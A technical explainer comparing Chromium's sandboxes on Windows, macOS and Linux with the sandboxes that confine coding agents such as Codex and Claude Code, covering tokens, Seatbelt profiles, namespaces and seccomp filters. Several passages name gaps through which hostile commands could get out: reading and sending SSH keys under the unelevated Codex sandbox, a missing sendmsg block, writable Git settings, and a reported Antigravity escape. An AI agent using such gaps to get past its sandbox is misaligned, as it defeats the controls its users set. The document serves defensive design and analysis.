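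These settings stopped many ordinary tools, but any program could ignore them. A Python script could open a network connection directly, and Windows would allow it. Wiesen calls the limits "advisory" and notes that even harmless programs with their own networking code would bypass them. Unlike Chromium's patched Windows functions, these settings had no kernel check behind them.

Administrator rights alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because Windows Firewall can match traffic by user, program, address or port, but not by a restricting SID in a token. In the first version, a rule based on the user would have cut off the developer's own programs as well as the agent's. A rule based on python.exe would have blocked Python everywhere, and a rule based on port 443 would have targeted secure web traffic rather than the agent.

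OpenAI therefore runs sandboxed commands under separate user accounts. The current version requires administrator permission once, during setup, and creates two local Windows accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing network access for the offline account. Commands still run with a write-restricted token and the same kinds of restricting SIDs, but the token now belongs to one of these accounts rather than to the developer.

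Starting a command this way was harder than Wiesen expected. His first plan was for Codex to log in as the sandbox account, restrict that account's token and start the command with it, but Windows didn't reliably allow the last step. Microsoft's documentation on restricted tokens gives a likely reason. A program normally needs a privilege reserved for system services to start a process with another token, unless that token is a restricted version of its own. The first sandbox met this exception because Codex and its commands ran as the same user.

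OpenAI got around the obstacle with a small program called the command runner. Codex starts the runner under the sandbox account, with that account's ordinary token. The runner then restricts its own token and starts the command.

Codex has to store the sandbox accounts' passwords so that it can log in to them. In January 2026, its developers switched to a form of encryption that any account on the computer can undo, because the administrator process that encrypted the passwords had been using a different account from the one that later needed to decrypt them. This encryption does little to protect the passwords from a sandboxed command. Codex now keeps the encrypted file in a folder whose access control list stops the sandbox accounts from reading it.

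Some companies block new accounts or firewall changes on their laptops. On those machines, Codex can fall back to the first version of the sandbox, whose network limits are advisory. OpenAI calls this version "unelevated" and recommends it only when the stronger "elevated" version doesn't work.

### Three files and four tokens

Suppose a developer named Ana is using Codex on a project in C:\shop. She also has an SSH key in her .ssh folder and a tax return in her Documents folder. The access control lists let Ana read and write all three, but give the Everyone group no access. Any program she starts in the usual way can open them.

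A compromised renderer tries to read the SSH key. Windows finds the entry that allows Ana, but her SID is deny-only in the renderer's token, so the entry doesn't count. No other entry allows the renderer access, so Windows denies the request. The second check would have failed too, because the list has no entry for the null SID. The renderer's attempts to write to the project or the tax return fail for the same reasons.

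With the unelevated Codex sandbox, a command can read the key because Ana's SID is still active in the token and Windows doesn't apply the restricting SIDs to reads. When the command writes to a source file in C:\shop, the first check succeeds because Ana may write there, and the second succeeds because the project's access list lets the synthetic SID write. When it tries to write to the tax return, the first check succeeds but the second fails because none of the three restricting SIDs has permission. If the command tries to change the project's .git folder, Windows refuses because of the entry that denies the synthetic SID.

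The elevated sandbox runs the command as a different user. Codex's setup gave the sandbox accounts write access to the project, so a write to the source file passes both checks. A write to the tax return fails the first check because the sandbox account has no right to change Ana's documents.

Reading is more complicated in this version because Windows users can't normally read each other's personal folders. OpenAI wanted commands to read whatever the developer could, so the setup program added read permissions for the sandbox accounts. This caused trouble with SSH keys because OpenSSH complains if any other user can read them, according to OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, a code change from February 2026. With that change, the setup program no longer grants read access to .ssh and nine other folders, including .aws, which can hold Amazon cloud credentials.

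A change in April went further, as efrazer-oai describes in *Filter Windows sandbox roots from SSH config dependencies*. Codex had just stopped granting access to the user's personal folder as a whole. The new code also reads the user's SSH settings to find keys kept in other folders, such as .keys, and excludes those folders too. With these changes, the sandbox account has no permission to read Ana's key, largely because OpenAI fixed a compatibility problem.

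| Action | Ana's ordinary token | Renderer | Codex, unelevated | Codex, elevated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Write a source file in the project | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write to the project's .git folder | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Write to the tax return | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Connect directly to the internet | Allowed | Refused | Allowed if the program ignores the proxy settings | Refused for the offline account |

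The unelevated sandbox is therefore weak against theft of secrets. A hostile command can read Ana's SSH key and open its own connection to send it out. Codex's default policy relies on the network block to protect readable secrets, but in this sandbox the block stops only programs that use the proxy settings.

Ana can't solve this by configuring the unelevated sandbox to hide the key. Windows ignores a write-restricted token's restricting SIDs when a command reads, so denying the synthetic SID read access to the key would have no effect. Denying Ana's own SID read access would lock her out too. The code change *feat* by viyatb-oai added read limits only to the elevated sandbox, and the unelevated one won't run with a policy that requires them.

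### AppContainer returns

Microsoft has since built a sandbox for coding agents on AppContainer, the feature Wiesen rejected. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June. MXC lets developers define what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, had already adopted MXC to restrict the code it runs.

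*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), based on a reading of the published code, reports that MXC's default Windows method gives each container an AppContainer identity with its own SID. Unlike the synthetic SID in Codex's token, this SID works with Windows Firewall, so MXC can write network rules for a single container without creating a separate user account. MXC can also apply some of Chromium's job limits, such as blocking the clipboard, and turn off win32k calls when the agent doesn't need to open windows.

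Recent versions of Windows have a function that accepts a complete policy and builds the sandbox from it. Where that function isn't available, the standard version of MXC controls file access by adding entries to the access control lists of the user's files, much as Codex does. It tries to remove these entries after each run, and it keeps a record so that it can remove them later if a crash prevents this.

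Holmwood examined how MXC works but didn't test whether an attacker could escape it. At the time, the project's documentation included a warning not to treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. Microsoft made MXC generally available in October 2026.

MXC also offers an option closer to Codex's current design, in which the agent runs in a separate Windows session under its own account. Wiesen said in June that OpenAI was working with Microsoft to combine Codex with MXC. MXC could replace some of the machinery OpenAI built, but his original objection to AppContainer remains. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent may change a website's code and read its server configuration, but has no other access unless someone grants it. A developer using such a policy still has to work out which other files the agent's tools will need.

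## How did Chrome's Seatbelt rules come to confine coding agents on macOS?

OpenAI's developers based Codex's macOS sandbox on rules that Chromium's developers had written for Chrome, then loosened the rules as programming tools failed under them. Both programs rely on Seatbelt, a part of the macOS kernel that checks a process's actions against a list of rules called a profile. Claude Code's sandbox uses it too, according to Anthropic. Applying a profile doesn't change the user's files, so Codex doesn't need the synthetic identities and permission entries it uses on Windows.

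### A profile, line by line

Developers write profiles in a dialect of Scheme, a programming language that puts every expression in parentheses. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, a system library compiles the profile and passes the result to the kernel. A short profile for a coding agent could look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
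(allow file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))
```

The first line gives the language version. The second makes the profile deny by default, so the kernel refuses any action that no other rule allows. The next two lines let a process start other programs, which on macOS usually means copying itself (a fork) and replacing the copy with the new program (an exec).

The asterisk in `file-read*` makes the rule cover a file's contents and its metadata, such as its size and date. The rule doesn't name a path, so it applies to every file. In the last line, `subpath` covers a folder and everything beneath it. `param` stands for a value that the harness fills in when it starts the command, so the same profile can serve every project.

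If Ana, the developer in the previous section's example, used this profile on a Mac, a command could read her SSH key and edit her source code but couldn't change her tax return. It couldn't connect to the internet either, because no rule allows network access. It also couldn't write to /dev/null, a device that shell scripts use to discard output, so a practical profile for an agent has to allow writes to it by name.

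The harness runs `sandbox-exec`, a command that comes with macOS, and gives it a profile and a shell command. `sandbox-exec` applies the profile and starts the shell. The profile stays in force for the life of the process, and every child process inherits it, according to *Sandbox rules* by the Mac security company North Pole Security. The shell therefore can't escape the sandbox by starting another program, and programs written without the sandbox in mind, such as Git and Python, need no changes.

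Chromium calls the system library directly. As kerrnel and rsesek, in *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, describe, the browser process sends a profile through a pipe to a small helper program, which applies it to itself before loading the rest of Chromium. (A later section explains why the order matters.)

A process can't remove its own profile, but another process can sometimes give it more access. The developers of nono, a sandbox for agents, note that a supervisor outside the sandbox can issue tokens that let a confined process access particular paths. Chromium's profiles accept such tokens for fonts that macOS keeps in hidden folders.

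### Files that are already open

As with handles on Windows, a process can still use file descriptors it opened before the profile took effect, according to Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*. If a harness left Ana's tax return open for writing and passed the descriptor to a command, the command could change the file despite the profile.

However, Seatbelt can refuse a program's control requests to a terminal even when the program already has an open descriptor for it. Programs use these requests to check, for example, whether their output is going to a terminal. The refusals affected interactive shells and Python sessions in Codex. *update sandbox policy to allow TTY* (jif-oai, 2025) added a rule that allows control requests on terminals.

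jif-oai acknowledged that, with this change, a command holding a descriptor for the wrong terminal could send that terminal control requests, including one that inserts text as if someone had typed it. jif-oai considered this risk acceptable because Codex gives a command only the terminal it created for that session.

### What Chromium's profiles allow

All of Chromium's confined processes on macOS share a common profile, and each type of process adds its own rules. The common profile (2017) denies access by default, then lets processes read Chromium's own program files, system libraries, time-zone data and some preference files. They can also read about 45 facts about the system, mostly about the processor, and write to a log file. The profile's only network rule allows two local connections for logging.

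The broadest rule lets a process read the metadata of any file on the disk, because a common function for working out a file's full path needs it. A hijacked renderer could therefore learn that Ana has an SSH key and how large it is, but couldn't read the key.

The profile also limits contact with system services, which processes reach through Mach, the kernel's messaging system. These services run outside the sandbox and do work for other programs, so each one acts as a broker that Chromium's developers didn't write. The common profile allows two services for logging, a third that looks up user accounts, and a fourth that the browser process provides. It explicitly blocks access to the service that handles preferences, so macOS instead reads the preference files from inside the process, where Chromium's file rules apply.

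Chromium's *renderer.sb* (2017) adds rules to these for what a renderer needs to draw a page, such as fonts, colour profiles and some graphics functions. It also allows a few more services, including one for notifications. Neither profile lets a renderer read Ana's documents or start a shell.

Chromium's developers found that macOS allows some operations even under `(deny default)`, including requests for information about other processes. The renderer profile therefore explicitly denies these operations, then allows the few that a renderer needs.

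### What Codex added for programming tools

The initial limits in Codex's profile applied to programs that Chromium's developers had never had to consider. In August 2025, *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) described a short Python script that failed in Codex's sandbox. The script started a second process and used a lock to make the two take turns. On macOS, Python builds such a lock from a POSIX semaphore, a kernel counter that processes can share, and the profile had no rule allowing semaphores.

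Hao added the rule under the comment "Added on top of Chrome profile". Hao had asked ChatGPT whether loosening the profile was safe, concluded that it was, and asked colleagues to look closely.

The next month, Rose (2025), in *core*, made eight changes at once, many of them for Bazel, a build tool that keeps a server running in the background. Most of the new permissions were already in Chromium's renderer profile, which Rose considered "fair game for codex commands". A separate change to let programs look up the current user, *allow mach-lookup for com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo*, relied on the same argument.

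| Addition to Codex's profile | What needed it | Chromium's renderer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSIX semaphores | Python's multiprocessing | Refused | Locks that other programs may be using |
| Signals within the same sandbox | Programs that manage child processes | Only to itself | Other sandboxed processes, which a command can stop |
| Process details within the same sandbox | Bazel | Allowed in part | What other sandboxed processes are doing |
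| All processor features | No particular tool | A fixed list | The exact type of processor |
| System load, process and routing data | Bazel | Refused | Details of running processes and network routes |
| User preferences | No particular tool | Allowed | The user's settings |
| User account lookup | Python and others | Allowed | Account names and related details |
| Power-management driver | Bazel | Allowed | Kernel code that may contain bugs |
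| Power-management service | Bazel | Refused, but allowed for the graphics process | A service outside the sandbox |
| Terminal control requests | Shells and interactive Python | Refused | Any terminal the command already holds |

Most of these expose little beyond what Codex already allowed. For example, access to preferences adds little when a command can already read almost every file. The driver and the power-management service deserve more caution, because a bug in either could let a hostile command escape the sandbox.

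Rose's argument has some force for the driver, since Chromium's developers assume that an attacker may take over a renderer and would have considered that risk when assessing the driver. The argument doesn't apply to the semaphores or the power-management service, which Chromium doesn't let renderers use. The developers were also writing rules for a process that couldn't start a shell or read the user's documents.

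Chromium limits which processor features sandboxed code can check, partly because a website could use them to recognise a visitor's computer. Its developers can write a short list because they know which features their own code checks. Codex's developers can't know this for every compiler, so Rose allowed checks for all processor features.

Codex adds the user's folders to the base profile when it starts a command, using code that other developers have since reused. For example, zerobox, a sandbox tool built on Codex's Seatbelt code, gives each writable folder a rule that excludes protected folders such as .codex. The rule excludes each protected folder's own path as well as its contents, because otherwise a command could create a .codex folder where none existed. If a user hides files that match a pattern, such as those ending in .env, zerobox also forbids deleting them, because a command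 could otherwise try to delete a hidden file to find out whether it exists.

Protecting folders also blocks ordinary work. OpenAI's *make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt* stopped Codex from writing to a project's .git folder. `git commit` has to write to that folder, so it failed by default, and Codex has to ask the user before it can commit.

Users who don't want commands to read almost everywhere can choose a stricter profile, which OpenAI says limits reading to the workspace and the system files that common developer tools need. This profile is closer to Chromium's list of libraries and frameworks, though it has to cover many more programs. In March 2026 Bolin removed a separate way to give individual commands extra macOS permissions, which OpenAI no longer wanted to offer.

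Other projects have reused the rules. BoxLite is another sandbox for agents, and its developers name both Codex and Chrome as the sources of its macOS profiles.

### Allowing everything except writes

A profile can also start with `(allow default)` and then deny particular actions. Google shipped both kinds in an early version of Gemini CLI. In *restricted networking for all sandboxing methods, new seatbelt profiles, updated docs*, the default profile, permissive-open, allowed everything except writes outside the project and a few other folders. The restrictive profiles denied actions by default and copied Chromium's list of system facts, with a link to the original lines.

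Both kinds of profile let commands read any file and write to the same folders. A permissive profile also let a command contact any system service and send signals to the user's other programs, so the command could stop Ana's text editor. Under a restrictive profile, a command could signal only itself and contact only one named service, which lists running processes.

A profile that started with `(deny default)` could still contain unsafe rules. Both kinds of profile let commands write to `.gitconfig`, the user's personal Git settings, which can make Git run other programs. A hostile command could change those settings so that Git ran a harmful program when the user later used it outside the sandbox.

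In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, Lisichkin (2026) describes escaping the sandbox of Antigravity, Google's coding editor. The sandbox's profile allowed everything by default, and the escape depended on an operation that its developers hadn't thought to refuse. Lisichkin argues that adding more refusals can't fix this, because macOS offers too many operations for anyone to list all the dangerous ones.

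That argument is persuasive because a developer who forgets a rule in an allow-by-default profile may hear about it only after an attack, since everything keeps working. In a deny-by-default profile, the same mistake stops some program from working, and a user complains.

The failures can be hard to diagnose, however. *Seatbelt Sandboxer*, from the security company Trail of Bits, lists programs that hang because they can't reach a service, and files that appear not to exist because the profile hides their metadata. A developer can look up the refusal in the system log, but a model may receive only the misleading error and try to restore a file that isn't missing.

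Zed's developers accepted this trouble when they narrowed the code editor's own profile, which had let commands contact every system service. *Tighten macOS Seatbelt sandbox permissions* replaced that rule with a list of allowed services and added instructions for finding which service is missing from the list if network names stop resolving or a command hangs.

Google has also moved Gemini CLI's default profile to the stricter kind. It now describes that profile, permissive-open, as denying by default, although the profile still allows broad reading and network access. *Gemini CLI 0.53.0* (2026), a release summary by Tech Dev Notes, reports that Google corrected its documentation on 28 July 2026. Users can also choose a strict profile that limits reading.

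### Depending on an undocumented interface

Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, which warns developers not to rely on it, but Lisichkin notes that this happened years ago and that everyone uses it anyway. Apple also doesn't document the profile language, so kerrnel and rsesek wrote a short guide for Chromium's developers. The public header, which lists the functions outside programs may call, omits the ones Chromium uses to apply a profile.

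Agent makers use Seatbelt largely because macOS already includes it. To sandbox a command, Zed needs Bubblewrap on Linux and the Windows Subsystem for Linux on Windows, but nothing extra on macOS. Apple's supported alternative, the App Sandbox, is meant for apps from its App Store rather than for whatever program an agent runs.

The interface has also lasted, and nono's developers call it private but "stable for years". Apple wrote profiles in the same language for WebKit, Safari's engine, and Mozilla wrote them for Firefox. Apple would have to replace Safari's sandbox before it could remove Seatbelt from the kernel. It could more easily drop the `sandbox-exec` command. That would break agents that use the command, but not Chromium, which calls the library.

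Smaller changes could also cause trouble, because a new version of macOS may need different files or services to perform the same task, and a deny-by-default profile will block them until someone adds a rule. Chromium's *OSX Sandboxing Design* notes that Apple publishes no list of what each system function needs. Chromium's developers once planned a different sandbox that would intercept all Mach connections, but Apple made that impossible when it rewrote the relevant part of macOS in version 10.10.

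Chromium's developers keep their profiles up to date for their own browser, so an agent maker that copied the rules has to repeat that work or copy the rules again. For example, Chromium's list of system facts now includes the amount of memory in the computer, but Gemini CLI's early copy did not.

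## How do namespaces and seccomp-bpf work together on Linux?

Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers that confine a renderer. The first is namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, other processes and the network. Chromium uses them to take away the renderer's access to all three. The second is seccomp-bpf, which runs a small filter program on each system call and limits how much of the kernel the renderer can reach. Codex and Claude Code use the same two features, but they let a command see nearly the whole disk, and their filters refuse far fewer system calls.

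### An empty directory and no network

Linux processes normally share one view of the machine. Each can list the others, open any file its user may open and use the machine's network connections. A process in a new process namespace can't find processes outside that namespace, so it can't signal or debug them. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside, and a new mount namespace has its own arrangement of files and folders.

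Creating any of these takes superuser powers, which a browser doesn't have. Chromium's original solution was a small setuid program. Setuid is a mark on a program file that makes Linux run the program with the rights of the file's owner, in this case the superuser. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the helper does the following:

1. It enters new process and network namespaces.
2. It starts a second privileged process that shares its file-system settings. That process moves the root directory for both of them to an empty, read-only folder.
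3. It blocks ordinary processes from attaching a debugger to it.
4. It gives up its special powers and switches from the superuser back to the user who is running the browser.

Suppose Ana, the developer from the earlier examples, now works on Linux, and a hostile page takes over one of her renderers. The renderer tries to open /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519. On Windows, its weakened token would block this read. On Linux, the renderer still runs as Ana, but the kernel looks for a folder called "home" in an empty directory and reports that no such file exists.

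A bug in a setuid helper could give an attacker superuser rights. Newer kernels offer an alternative, the user namespace, which has its own set of user identities. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces*, a process can have full privileges inside a user namespace while remaining an ordinary process outside it. An ordinary process can therefore create a user namespace, then use its privileges there to create the other kinds of namespace. Chromium has done this since version 43 wherever the kernel supports it, and keeps the setuid helper for other machines. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces, as a later section explains.

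### The zygote

A process with an empty root directory can't load its own libraries. Chromium avoids this by starting renderers from a prototype renderer called the zygote, which the browser launches when it starts. The zygote loads the program and the common libraries. When the browser needs another renderer, it signals the zygote to fork. The copy already has its code in memory and doesn't have to open the program file. The zygote also sets up the namespaces and keeps track of them.

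Chromium also forks renderers from the zygote so that their version always matches the running browser's. On Windows and macOS, the browser starts each renderer from the program file on disk. If it did so on Linux and an update replaced that file while the browser was open, the old browser process would start new renderers that it couldn't communicate with. Forking also saves up to 8 MB of memory per renderer and about 57 million processor cycles of start-up work, or about 0.02 seconds at 3 GHz.

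A harness can't do the same for a shell command. `npm test` starts a shell, then Node.js, then whatever programs the project's tests call. Linux has to load each of them from disk, so an agent's command needs a file system that contains them from the start.

### Why neither layer is enough alone

A renderer that namespaces have cut off from files and the network can still make system calls, and a bug in the kernel code behind any of them could let an attacker escape. Any given program has no use for many of these calls. *Introducing Chrome's next-generation Linux sandbox* (2012), a post by a Chrome engineer, notes that a program can move data through a pipe with either the ordinary `read` and `write` calls or the specialised `vmsplice` call. The result is similar, but `vmsplice` runs different kernel code, which an attacker may find easier to exploit. Namespaces don't distinguish between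 these calls, but a seccomp-bpf filter can allow `read` and `write` while refusing `vmsplice`.

Chromium's developers couldn't use a seccomp-bpf filter to limit a process to opening files in a folder called /public. The filter receives only the memory address of the file name and can't read the name stored there. Even if it could, the check wouldn't be safe, because another thread in the process could change the name afterward. The Linux kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other mechanisms.

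Filters also differ between processes, so a hijacked renderer that could write into the memory of a process with a looser filter could make that process issue calls that the renderer's own filter blocks. The renderer might do this through debugging calls or through the files in `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about processes. A filter that blocked the debugging calls would still leave the `/proc` files, which a process can open with an ordinary `open`. The first layer closes both routes. It also cuts off the network, which Chromium's developers found difficult to do with a filter.

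### How a filter decides

Chrome began using seccomp-bpf for renderers in 2012, soon after Linux 3.5 introduced the feature. The "bpf" in the name refers to a simple language that Linux already had for tcpdump, which monitors network traffic. The kernel can safely run a BPF program written by an ordinary user because the program can't contain loops and so always finishes.

Before a process without special privileges can install a filter, it has to set a flag called no_new_privs. From then on, neither the process nor its children can gain privileges by starting a setuid program. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* describes the attack this prevents. Some setuid programs start as the superuser and then make a system call to give up their superuser privileges. Without the flag, an attacker could start such a program under a filter that reports success without running the call, and the program would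 keep running as the superuser.

The process then hands the kernel a filter of up to 4,096 instructions. Every later system call triggers the filter, which receives a small record containing:

- the number of the system call;
- a value for the processor architecture, such as x86-64;
- the address of the instruction that made the call;
- up to six arguments, as plain numbers.

The filter returns one of these verdicts, listed from the highest precedence to the lowest:

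| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without running the call |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a SIGSYS signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| Notify | Forwards the call to a supervising process |
| Trace | Forwards the call to an attached debugger |
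| Log | Runs the call and records it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process starts a different program. A process can add more filters if the existing ones allow it. The kernel then runs all of them and applies the result with the highest precedence, so a new filter can't allow a system call that an earlier one blocks.

### Two calls through one filter

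Three kinds of instruction are enough for a useful filter. As rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026) shows, they load a value, compare it and jump, or return a verdict. The Linux manual includes an eight-instruction example that refuses a single system call. In plain words, with `write` as that call, it looks like this:

```
0  load the architecture value
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 7
2  load the system call number
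3  if it is greater than 0x3fffffff, go to 7
4  if it is not 1 (write), go to 6
5  return error 99
6  allow the call
7  kill the process
```

The example program installs this filter and then calls `execve`, system call number 59, to start `whoami`, a command that prints the user's name. The architecture matches at line 1, and 59 is below the limit at line 3. The number isn't 1, so the filter jumps from line 4 to line 6 and the kernel runs the call.

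`whoami` is now running under the same filter. It looks up the user's name and calls `write` to print it. This call also passes lines 1 and 3, but its system call number is 1, so the filter continues to line 5. The kernel skips the call and returns error 99, so `whoami` can't print anything.

Lines 1 and 3 are needed because the same operation can have more than one number. An x86-64 processor can also run programs that use the older 32-bit convention, which numbers its calls differently. A third convention, x32, has the same architecture value as x86-64 but sets an extra bit in the call number. Without line 3, a program could call `write` by its x32 number and avoid line 4.

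More generally, a program may get around a filter that lists forbidden calls because Linux often has several calls for one job. If it can't use `write`, for example, it may get the same result from `writev`. The manual strongly recommends listing the permitted calls instead, since kernel developers may also add dangerous new ones.

### Passing a refused call to a broker

Library code may try to open a file directly even though the filter blocks `open`. Chromium can handle this with the trap verdict, which makes the kernel skip the call and send a SIGSYS signal. The signal identifies the blocked call and triggers a handler that Chromium has installed in the same process. The handler can return an error, imitate the call or have a broker perform it. Like Chromium's patched Windows functions, the handler keeps existing code working but adds no security.

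With seccomp's notify verdict, available since Linux 5.0, the kernel forwards a system call to a supervisor outside the confined program. The supervisor can open a file itself and insert the descriptor into the waiting process. Because the program doesn't need a handler inside it, a broker could serve unmodified programs such as Git. However, the supervisor has to copy the file name out of the program's memory before checking it, and then use only that copy, because the program could change the original.

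### From an empty directory to nearly the whole disk

Claude Code and Codex set up their namespaces with Bubblewrap, a command-line tool that doesn't need administrator rights. Bubblewrap starts with an empty root directory, much like a renderer's, and the harness then chooses what to put in it. bubblewrap's *BWRAP(1)* documents the options. A shortened command for Ana's project could look like this:

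```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net
      --ro-bind / /
      --dev /dev
      --proc /proc
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop
      --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git
      npm test
```

The first line creates new user, process and network namespaces. The second mounts the computer's whole file system read-only inside the sandbox. The next two lines add basic devices and a new /proc folder that shows only the processes in the sandbox. Bubblewrap applies these options in order, so the next line can make the project folder writable, and the line after that can make .git read-only again.

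If `npm test` tries to change Ana's tax return, the kernel rejects the write with a read-only file system error. It can still read her SSH key, because `--ro-bind / /` makes the host's whole file system visible inside the sandbox. bubblewrap's developers stress that the tool has no security policy of its own and that the protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it.

| | Chromium renderer | Codex command, default mode | Claude Code command, sandbox on |
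|---|---|---|---|
| File system | Empty and read-only | Whole disk read-only, workspace writable | Whole disk readable minus denied directories, working directory writable |
| Network namespace | New, with no connection | New, with no connection | New, with a route to a proxy |
| Seccomp filter | Refuses calls that aren't on its list | Allows calls that aren't on its list | Optional, blocks Unix sockets |

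Coding agents use the same sandbox layers as Chromium, but with different defaults for file access. A Chromium renderer starts with no access to files and receives individual ones from the browser process. An agent's command can reach nearly the whole disk unless the harness restricts it. For example, Anthropic lets Claude Code users hide their home directory and then make the project visible again.

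Mounts can also replace a file, which Seatbelt rules can't do. If Ana asks Claude Code to mask a credential file on Linux, a command that opens the file's path gets a copy with a placeholder instead of the secret. A proxy outside the sandbox puts the real value into requests to approved sites. On macOS, Claude Code can only stop the command from reading the file, so a tool that needs the file to log in doesn't work.

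However, a mount can only cover a path that exists. To stop a command from creating a settings file that doesn't exist yet, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file there while the command runs. If something kills the session before cleanup, the empty file stays behind and may later prevent Claude Code from saving Ana's settings. Seatbelt avoids this because its rules can apply to a path where no file exists.

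On Linux, as on macOS, Codex makes the .git folder read-only, which blocks commits. Within that folder, Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file, which can make Git run other programs. An ordinary `git commit` can therefore still work in the sandbox.

The network namespace also gives each Claude Code command on Linux a private localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Ana's tests can start a server and connect to it, but they can't connect directly to a database she started outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running commands that need such a connection outside the sandbox.

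### Landlock's smaller role

In 2025, Codex controlled access to files with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process restrict itself and its children. The process first lists the kinds of access to control, such as reading and writing. It then adds rules that allow some of them beneath particular folders, and applies the whole set to itself. The kernel refuses any listed access that no rule allows.

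OpenAI's Landlock code allows reads anywhere under `/` and writes in the workspace and to `/dev/null`. Landlock doesn't need namespaces. It also avoids the seccomp filter's problem with file names, because it checks the file the kernel is about to open rather than a memory address.

OpenAI added Bubblewrap to Codex in February 2026. In March it made Bubblewrap the default, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, and left Landlock as a fallback that users have to choose. OpenAI probably switched because a Landlock rule that grants access to a folder also covers everything inside it, and another rule can't revoke part of that access. If a rule lets a command write to a project folder, Landlock alone can't keep the .git folder inside it read-only.

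Bubblewrap can handle nested exceptions, such as OpenAI's example of a writable folder containing a hidden folder that contains another writable folder. Before a correction in March, Codex could lose one of these exceptions by applying the mounts in the wrong order. Codex no longer uses Landlock for policies that Landlock can't enforce.

The change made Codex dependent on namespaces, which some containers block. OpenAI notes that the change also ended support for Windows Subsystem for Linux 1. Other developers use both mechanisms too. runok's *Linux Sandbox (Landlock + seccomp)* describes a tool that arranges the file system with Bubblewrap, limits access to it with Landlock and filters network calls with seccomp.

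Chromium doesn't use Landlock, but its developers write that they would like to, and they mention a proposed policy for the graphics process. Landlock would add little to a renderer that already has an empty root directory. The graphics process would probably benefit more, because it currently relies on seccomp-bpf for both layers and Landlock can allow access to particular files.

### What the agents' filters block

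Chromium's developers have to list every system call a renderer might need, including calls made by third-party libraries, whereas Codex's filter allows everything except a short list. In OpenAI's code from early 2026, the filter blocks most calls that set up or use network connections, along with `ptrace`, which lets one process control another. It also blocks io_uring, an interface for submitting batches of operations to the kernel. Trail of Bits warns that programs can use io_uring to perform some operations without going through the filter. A blocked call returns a "not permitted" error, so the program can report the problem and exit normally.

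The seccomp-bpf filter was once Codex's only barrier to the network, since Landlock handled only files. The network namespace now blocks internet traffic too, but it doesn't cut off every local connection. Programs on the same computer often communicate through Unix sockets, many of which appear as files on the disk. A command that can see the whole disk can find these sockets, and a read-only mount doesn't stop it from connecting to them.

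The best-known danger is Docker, whose background service usually runs as the superuser and takes instructions through a Unix socket. Anthropic warns that any command able to reach this socket effectively has access to the whole computer. Codex's filter blocks `connect`, the system call a command would need to reach Docker. It still allows pairs of connected sockets, because tools such as `cargo clippy`, a checker for Rust code, use them to manage their child processes.

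The list has at least one gap, since it includes `sendto` and `sendmmsg` but not `sendmsg`, which can do similar work. The gap doesn't affect internet traffic, because the network namespace has no connection to use. But a command could probably still use `sendmsg` to reach a local service that accepts messages without a prior connection.

Claude Code uses its filter more narrowly, to block Unix sockets, and users can run the sandbox without it. The filter is especially important on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, where a sandboxed command could otherwise start a Windows program outside the sandbox by sending a request to Windows through a Unix socket.

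Neither agent's seccomp-bpf filter does much to reduce the kernel's attack surface, which is the purpose of Chromium's second layer. Both filters mainly block resources that the namespaces leave accessible, and any program the model runs can still make most system calls.

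## Why can a shell not run under a renderer's system-call filter?

If a harness installed a Chromium renderer's seccomp-bpf filter and then tried to start Bash, the filter would block `execve`, the system call that starts a program. Allowing `execve` wouldn't help much, because the filter would also block Bash from opening its libraries.

### What the filter allows

Chromium's rules for a renderer come in two layers. The first is a baseline policy that many kinds of confined process share, and it allows about 60 system calls outright on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine. With these a process can use descriptors it already has, manage its memory, wait for events, handle signals and look up its own identity. The second layer, *bpf_renderer_policy_linux.cc* (2013), adds about ten more in release 139, including one that resizes a block of memory.

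The filter allows another 30 or so calls only with certain arguments. A renderer can use `clone` to create a thread but not a new process, and `kill` to signal only itself. It can create a pair of connected Unix sockets, but no other kind of socket. `ioctl` sends control requests to devices and is potentially "very powerful", according to a comment in Chromium's code. The filter allows three of these requests. In total, a renderer can use about 100 of Linux's more than 300 calls.

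The filter returns an error for some of the remaining calls, those that a library might reasonably try, so that the library can do something else. After a refused `sendfile`, for example, a program can copy the data with `read` and `write`. The filter also reports that `clone3` doesn't exist, because it can't follow the pointer to the call's settings, and the C library then uses the older `clone`. Calls that open files or connect to a network also return errors.

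The renderer crashes if it makes any of the remaining calls. They include `ptrace`, which debuggers use, and any call that Chromium's developers haven't classified, so the filter also covers calls that Linux adds later.

### How Chromium keeps the list short

Chromium Blog's *A safer playground for your Linux and Chrome OS renderers* (2012) explains that a renderer needs few system calls because other processes act as brokers, opening files and network connections for it. The renderer can then work with `read` and `write` and doesn't need `open` or `connect`.

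Chromium recommends very good test coverage under the sandbox to find every call that a renderer needs. According to comments in the policy, renderers may change their own memory limit because WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in web pages, needs it, and some scheduling calls are allowed because Abseil, a C++ library, uses them heavily.

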